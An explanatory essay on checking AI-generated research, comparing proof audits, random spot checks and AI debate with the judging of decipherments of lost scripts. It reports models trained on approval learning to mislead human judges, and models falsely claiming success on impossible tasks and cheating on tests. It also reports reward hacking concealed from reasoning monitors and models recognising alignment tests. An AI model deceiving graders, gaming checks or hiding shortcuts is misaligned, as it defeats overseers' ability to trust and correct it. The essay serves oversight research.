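Auditors used two checkers on the code from another OpenAI result, the proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. A matrix is a table of numbers, and the result means that multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^2.25 steps and no fewer. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the paper is 111 pages long. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the auditors rebuilt 592 modules of the Lean code and that checkers written in two different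 programming languages accepted all 95,910 declarations, so a false proof would have had to get past both.

The auditors also examined the subject of one theorem, which sets a minimum size for any network of a special kind that can test whether the items on a list are all different. Computer scientists usually ask such questions about ordinary circuits of logic gates, so the auditors proved in Lean that a circuit can be translated into a network of this kind. They also constructed a network that performs the test. If none existed, the theorem would be true only because it applied to nothing.

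A person can accept a proof on these grounds without understanding why it works. Sometimes a mathematician provides the explanation, as Shpilka (2026) did for the faster method in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes that independent auditors test understanding at AI companies by picking a piece of research and asking the people responsible for it to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could.

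### Checking parts at random

Most arguments will never be formalized in Lean, but a person may be able to check a few randomly chosen parts. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) borrow computer science's idea of an interactive proof, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier who can ask questions. Their verifier is a person who sometimes makes mistakes, so they track both the chance of accepting a wrong answer and the chance of rejecting a right one.

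Suppose an AI system says that the product of two matrices, A and B, is C. A reviewer can check this without redoing the multiplication. They pick a random column of zeros and ones, multiply it by B and then by A, and compare the result with C times the same column. If C is right, the two results always match. If one entry of C is wrong, they differ whenever the random column has a 1 in the corresponding place, which is half the time. Several wrong entries can cancel each other out, but for at most half of the possible columns.

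A perfect reviewer who ran five of these checks would accept a wrong answer at most once in 32 tries. Now suppose that the reviewer carries out each check correctly with probability *c*, and that the AI system supplies what the reviewer needs with probability *a*. After *n* checks,

chance of accepting a wrong answer ≤ (1 − c/2)^n

chance of accepting a right answer ≥ (a × c)^n

Both numbers fall as *n* grows, so every extra check also gives a right answer another chance to fail. Zhang and colleagues work through an example with 20-by-20 matrices, in which *a* is 0.99 and *c* is also about 0.99. They want to accept at most 5% of wrong answers and reject at most 10% of right ones. Under their assumptions, the limits on the two error rates are:

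| What the reviewer does | Wrong answers accepted, at most | Right answers rejected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the whole matrices | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Four random checks | 6.5% | 7.1% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 8.9% |
| Six random checks | 1.7% | 13.4% |

Five is the only number of checks that meets both targets. With six, the reviewer can put less effort into each check and makes mistakes more often. Multiplying the whole matrices would be an exact test if the reviewer did it perfectly, but the calculation is long enough that mistakes become a problem.

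The figures for human reliability are invented, and no people took part. If the full multiplication were half as taxing as Zhang and colleagues assume, both of its error rates would fall to 3.4%, and the random checks would be unnecessary.

Random checks work much less well on a conference timetable. Zhang and colleagues consider one with ten sessions and 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. If the timetable breaks only one requirement, checking one at random has a 1% chance of finding the violation. A reviewer who carries out 90% of checks correctly would need 332 passed checks in a row to bring the chance of accepting a bad timetable below 5%. The same reviewer would almost certainly reject a good timetable long before that, and checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker.

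A few random checks are more likely to catch an error that makes many of the possible checks fail. One wrong entry in a matrix product makes half of all possible checks fail, while one clash in a timetable makes only one fail. Errors in a cipher key can be of either kind. Checking a few random passages will probably expose a wrong value for a common sign, but not for a sign that occurs only twice.

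The limits on error also apply only to a single fixed claim. When a reviewer finds a mistake, a language model often offers a new answer. If the reviewer checks each new answer from scratch, with a 5% chance of accepting a wrong one, the chance of accepting at least one of ten wrong answers is about 40%.

In practice, people mostly question an AI system about whatever seems doubtful to them, with no guarantee that this will expose a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by having one model question another. On 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers unchanged and 15% of the wrong ones. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was correct. A stronger pair did better on the same questions. Gemini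 3.1 Pro accepted 73% of GPT-5.5's correct answers and 37% of its wrong ones.

### Letting an opponent find the flaw

A reviewer who spot-checks a timetable will find a single clash only by luck, but someone who knows where it is can point to it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed using this difference to supervise AI. In their method, called debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person judges.

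Suppose the models disagree about the total of an account with 1,024 entries, which the judge has no time to add up. The model defending the total must give a subtotal for each half, and the judge checks that the two subtotals add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too, and the opponent picks a wrong one. The defender then splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds, the judge has done ten additions instead of 1,023, and the models are arguing about a single entry, which the judge can look up.

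Debate can in principle settle much harder questions than this. A judge who can't tell which side is winning a game of chess can still recognise checkmate. If two perfect players finish the game, the result shows who was winning, although the judge has seen only one of a huge number of possible continuations. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) explains the general result. Alone, the judge can solve only problems that take a computer a reasonable number of steps. By judging a debate, the same person can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take longer than the age of the universe. This assumes that both debaters argue perfectly and that the judge makes no mistakes.

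Early experiments with real models were encouraging. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges got 88% of the questions right, compared with 60% without help, and language model judges got 76%, compared with 48%. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker models as judges. Debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but on other tasks it was not reliably better than letting the judge answer alone. In both studies, judges did better with two debaters than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

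These experiments did not settle what happens when the opponent knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, described this problem in 2020, and researchers call such arguments obfuscated. Suppose a number with hundreds of digits is the product of two large primes. A dishonest debater says it is prime and splits this into a thousand claims, each that no factor lies in a certain range. Together the ranges cover every possible value of the smaller factor, so exactly one claim is false. Quick tests can show the opponent that the number isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. An opponent who has to pick one claim to attack therefore has a one in a thousand chance of picking the false one. In this case the opponent could show the judge the quick test instead, but many arguments have no such shortcut.

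In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a way around this. The prover still divides the claim into parts, but the opponent, called the estimator, gives each part a probability instead of choosing one to attack. In the example, the estimator can give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor, which implies that about one of the thousand claims is false. The prover may challenge any estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. A prover who doesn't know where the factor lies gains little by challenging, because every estimate is as good as the prover's own. The honest side therefore needs only about as much computing power as the dishonest one.

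This works only if true claims have stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change when the probabilities of the parts change slightly. An argument that fails if any one of its thousand parts is false is not stable. Even if every part is true, an estimator can give each a probability of 99.9%, and if the parts are independent, the probability that all of them are true falls to 37%.

All of this theory concerns debaters that are already skilled at winning. Lechner and colleagues point out that models have to learn this skill during training, when they receive only the judge's verdicts and never the right answers. In one of their examples, competing models may give the wrong answer half the time, while cooperating models make at most one mistake.

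The judge's mistakes can seriously impair training even if the models cooperate. In another example, the models have to work out which of two answers is always right. With a perfect judge, they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long the training lasts. If a third of the verdicts are wrong, they may do no better than guessing. More generally, if the models would make at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, *k* wrong verdicts can add a number of mistakes proportional to *k* times *d*. If a learner is shown the answers directly and *k* of them are wrong, this adds little more than *k* mistakes over a long period.

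Lechner and colleagues also think the advantage of future AI systems is more likely to come from having learned facts about the world that people haven't than mainly from computing power. Debate can lead a judge to a single entry in an account, but this helps only because the judge can look the entry up. A debate about a lost script might end with whether a phrase sounds natural in a language nobody has spoken for 3,000 years, which the judge can't look up.

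### Evidence that doesn't divide

If Ventris and Beattie had debated the tripod tablet under these rules, Beattie could have pointed the judge to *qe-to*, which matched no known Greek word. A judge who looked only at that part of the tablet would probably have ruled against Ventris, who was right. One false step ruins a proof, so an opponent who finds one should win, but a correct decipherment usually contains several passages that make no sense.

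The alternative is to judge each piece of evidence separately and add up the results. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which William Saunders and his co-authors showed each judge only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some bad arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

Small errors of judgement matter a lot when a case rests on many weak facts. Suppose there are 40 independent facts, each 1.2 times as likely if a reading is right as if it is wrong. Together they multiply the odds in its favour by 1.2^40, or about 1,470. (Facts that share a source would add less.) A judge who saw only one of them would probably call it worthless, and a judge who did that 40 times would reject a strong case. But a judge who is slightly too generous and rates 40 worthless facts at 1.2 each will be almost certain of a reading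 that has no support. Someone who sees the whole case has to weigh the same facts, but can at least notice that they all favour the same reading, or that the solver has exaggerated every one.

With codes and artificial languages, a judge may not even be able to assess the pieces separately. Láng calls the evidence for such solutions circular. In the Rohonc Codex, for example, the readings "five" and "loaves" support each other because they occur in the same story. A judge who checks each meaning by assuming the others are correct will approve them all, and would also approve a false reading that was equally consistent.

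A fixed key is the part of a decipherment best suited to checking in small steps, because critics can apply it to random passages and judge them one at a time. But the method of Zhang and colleagues requires a known chance that a wrong answer will fail each check. Algebra guarantees that this chance is at least one half for a matrix product, but nobody knows the chance for a lost script, and it may be very small. When Raghavendra allowed loose spelling rules, wrong Sanskrit keys produced readings for more than 93% of his meaningless seals. A critic who tried one of those keys on ten random seals would have seen it succeed on all ten about half the time.

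## What changes when the answer comes from a system trained to win approval?

William Newbold believed his mistaken reading of the Voynich manuscript, and the mistake did not change in response to his critics. He had read cracks in the ink as shorthand, and Manly could still see that they were cracks when he looked ten years later.

An AI model's answers adapt to its graders, which may be people or other programs, because training favours whatever scores well. If the graders can't tell right answers from wrong ones that look right, training rewards both, even if nobody intends any deception.

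A system trained to win approval is more like a forger than a mistaken scholar, because a forger works on whatever the experts will examine. But a model in training can get millions of attempts, while a forger gets only a few.

### The errors a check misses

Suppose a model makes 100,000 attempts at a hard question, and a grader approves every right answer along with any wrong answer that is persuasive enough. The outcome depends on which of the two is more common:

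| | Right | Wrong but persuasive | Share of approved answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question | 100 | 2,000 | 5% |
| Same question, stricter grader | 100 | 20 | 83% |
| Harder question, stricter grader | 1 | 20 | 5% |

In the first row, training rewards persuasive wrong answers 20 times as often as right ones. A stricter grader fixes this only until the questions get harder.

Training also makes the grader's approval less informative. At first the grader rejects most wrong answers, so its approval is evidence that an answer is right. As the model learns what passes, a growing share of its remaining mistakes are ones the grader misses. If the grader ends up approving everything, its approval can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

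How much this matters depends on what the check misses. People judging a long argument miss far more than the Lean kernel, which misses very little apart from badly stated theorems and bugs in its own code. A model trained against the kernel therefore mostly learns to prove theorems.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on human judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people grade some answers, and a second model learns to imitate their grades. The main model then learns to produce answers that the second model grades highly, because people are too slow to grade everything.

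Wen and colleagues trained two small models to win approval. The first answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. They trained one version of it on scores from a model that imitated people who had judged similar arguments, and another on scores from a model that imitated ordinary chatbot users. The second small model wrote programs. A pilot study had shown that people check a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded this model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

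Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody told them whether an answer came from before or after the training.

| What the model trained against | Judges' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people judging arguments | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
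| Imitation of chatbot users | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Two simple tests per program | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

After the models were trained, the judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers, but the models were hardly more accurate. In the first row, the judges did worse than chance. Using more judges would not have helped. If every question were equally hard and the judges erred independently, a majority vote of nine would have been right only about 30% of the time.

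Before training, people could often tell the first model was wrong because it invented irrelevant evidence, or started by defending one option and ended up defending the other. After training, it invented authoritative-sounding statistics and kept to one conclusion. The programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely on running tests, and some wrong programs passed every test a student wrote. In one example, the students' tests found errors in the untrained model's program but none in the trained model's, although the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests for the problem and the untrained model's passed 58.3%.

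The students judging the programs spent slightly longer on the later ones, so they had not become lazier. Training itself was not the cause either, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for answers that were actually correct, accuracy improved and the remaining mistakes misled people far less.

These models are now very old, and the judges had only a few minutes and no AI help. With a whole afternoon, they would presumably have caught more errors. But they could have looked up the answer in the passage in front of them, while a specialist judging a reading of the Indus seals has no passage to check it against.

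### Claiming success on impossible tasks

Newer models also claim successes they haven't had. In tests by the outside group Apollo Research, included in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5, the model falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task 29% of the time. The rate was 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Apollo found no deceptive actions by GPT-5.5 in its other tests of this kind.

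Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 45% of the time on Anthropic's impossible tasks, but only 12.5% of the time when the instructions told it not to. The model therefore had an alternative in many of the cases where it cheated.

Ordinary work gives a better idea of how often users encounter this. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include making up research results. The company partly blames "overeagerness to complete the task". A model would plausibly learn this if training rewarded reports of success more often than honest reports of failure. But none of these figures shows how much of the behaviour comes from training.

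How far to trust a report of success depends on what share of the tasks are possible. Suppose a model solves every possible task and falsely reports success on 29% of impossible ones. If five tasks in 100 are impossible, only about 1.5% of its reported successes are false. If 80 are impossible, more than half of its reported successes are false (about 23 out of 43). Nobody knows what share of undeciphered scripts are impossible to read with the texts we have.

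### Penalising what a model writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the developers didn't intend. An obvious next step is to penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions such a shortcut.

Google did this by accident, and Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the result as a reason not to do it deliberately. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to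 36.4%.

Anyone who counted only the words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. If shortcuts increased by 26%, as the signs of them did, there were about 46 unmentioned shortcuts at the end for every 11 at the start.

In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. But this was one small run, and the penalized model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so reading its reasoning was still a useful check, though a less reliable one than before.

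A model's reasoning may become dishonest even when training does not target it directly. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments on open models with a common training penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. A model trained this way learned to hack the reward while claiming in its reasoning that it was really solving the problem. Perhaps the penalty kept the reasoning close to what the original model would have written, while the solutions changed.

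### Would the same problems have troubled decipherers?

Bowkis and colleagues apply this worry to a plan in which AI agents gradually take over the research into whether the next generation of AI is safe. They argue that even if no agent tries to sabotage the work, the agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, because people would have trained them on tasks that people judge badly. They also give several reasons besides overlapping evidence why an AI system's mistakes could be harder to catch than a human researcher's, though not all of these reasons apply equally to lost scripts.

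Training for approval pushes an AI system towards the answers its graders favor. Human scholars also feel pressure to win approval, but Yuri Knorozov kept arguing that Maya writing recorded syllables despite Eric Thompson's attacks. An AI system trained in 1950 on answers graded by Thompson would have learned to find star gods on the Maya monuments instead of kings, and its readings would then have seemed to confirm his theory.

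Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that people would not think to look for. In their example, an agent writes a test for whether a model is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals, and puts the word "scheming" in the file name, where the model can see it. Critics of decipherments know what to look for from two centuries of human mistakes, but a system that works from photographs might guess the meaning of a seal's inscription from the way a museum lit the seal.

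When people and AI systems make different kinds of mistakes, their agreement is better evidence that an answer is correct. Training for human approval weakens this evidence because it removes the strange mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they accept.

The amount of work is a simpler problem. A specialist who accepts 1% of false readings will accept one a year if 100 arrive and 100 a year if 10,000 arrive, even without getting tired. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI already writes at least 75% of their new code. In leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code has grown and reviewers leave fewer comments per line.

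Future AI research may also depend on arguments that people can't follow, perhaps because they use new concepts. This would matter more for safety than for decipherment. Even if a decipherer finds a key in a dream or through an incomprehensible calculation, others can test it on new texts. There may be no comparable test for a claim about the safety of a future AI system, so people would have to judge the argument itself.

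The biggest difference is still how much harm a mistake can do. Scholars gave four Luwian signs the wrong sounds, which did no harm in the decades before new evidence corrected them, but a wrong safety assessment might do a great deal. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science relies on such later corrections, and that this works better in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

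This part of their case depends on how bad the first serious mistake would be. If unsafe systems mostly fail early and in small ways, developers can learn from the failures, as they do now when a model's cheating is easy to spot. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about how dangerous a misaligned superintelligence would be. The evidence about persuasive answers weakens the hope that careful reviewers would notice the problem in time, though it doesn't settle that disagreement.

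### Which tests resist training?

Decipherers designed their tests for solvers who were fooling themselves. A system trained against one of these tests can learn to pass it without being right, unless some of the evidence is beyond the system's influence.

If graders reject readings with many exceptions, training favours readings that hide them. The system could, for example, decide in advance which marks are variants of the same sign and which seals are too damaged to use. These decisions look like routine preparation, but they give it room to make the reading fit. The test is much more reliable if other people draw up the list of signs and a simple program applies the key to every text. Shannon's calculation counts all the possible keys, including those the system never tried, so it applies however hard training pushed towards readable text. But it depends on the language ruling out most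 wrong readings, which a list of names may not do.

A system that has learned to recognise scrambled texts could defeat a control that uses them by translating them badly and the real texts well. Shuffling the meanings among the signs after the system has finished its work avoids this, because the system has no part in that control.

**Prediction.** A system rewarded for correct predictions may learn to make safe or vague ones, or to influence the outcome. For example, an agent that predicts a software project will finish late could delay the project if it is also writing the software. Ventris could not influence the tripod tablet that supported his 1952 decipherment of Linear B, because a scribe had written it thousands of years earlier. An AI system would have just as little influence over a newly found inscription, provided that somebody else chooses which predictions count.

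Models that have learned to please the same kind of grader may agree because they learned to make the same persuasive mistakes. Vaid's agents saw each other's work, but models can share these mistakes without doing so. People aren't independent readers either if the model was trained on the approval of people like them. Valsorda's program was a much better second check on the elliptic-curve seeds because it didn't judge Claude's explanation.

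**Consistency** is probably the easiest test to train for. The models that misled Wen and colleagues' readers had become more consistent in defending wrong answers, and Paleka's forecaster removed many of its contradictions without reliably making better forecasts. A consistent reading is more convincing if it also has to match something fixed outside it. In Linear A, the number beside *ku-ro* has to fit the entries above it, which a scribe wrote some 3,500 years ago, but this supports the meaning of only that one word.

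### Keeping some tests out of training

Developers can address much of this by keeping some tests out of training. A model can't have learned to get past a test that has never influenced it. This worked well in the programming experiment. Training rewarded programs based on only two simple tests per problem, but the problems had 34 tests on average, and the full set showed that the programs had hardly improved.

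The same experiment shows the limits of this reply. The students' own tests had not been used in training either, but wrong programs still passed them because the tests resembled the simple ones that had been used. A test therefore has to be new to the model and also check for different errors than the training tests did. A specialist who has never graded an AI system's translations is not much of a safeguard if she is convinced by the same things as the people who have.

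A hidden test also loses value each time developers act on the result. Suppose it has 100 yes-or-no questions and developers see only the total score. Someone who changes one answer at a time and checks the score will know all the right answers after 101 attempts. Developers don't normally do this on purpose, but if they repeatedly try changes and keep those that raise the score, they have started to train on the test, even though the questions were never in the model's training data.

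A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo found clear signs in GPT-5.5's written reasoning that it suspected its alignment was being tested in 22.1% of samples, compared with 17.3% and 11.7% for early versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex, respectively. In one test that gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose, these signs appeared in 52% of samples. It still scored 99.6%, but OpenAI notes that the model's awareness makes the result harder to interpret.

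Most questions with no answer key have no equivalent of the full set of 34 tests to keep hidden. For a lost script, the best substitute is newly discovered inscriptions, but each one works as an unseen test only until somebody publishes it and the next model is trained on it.
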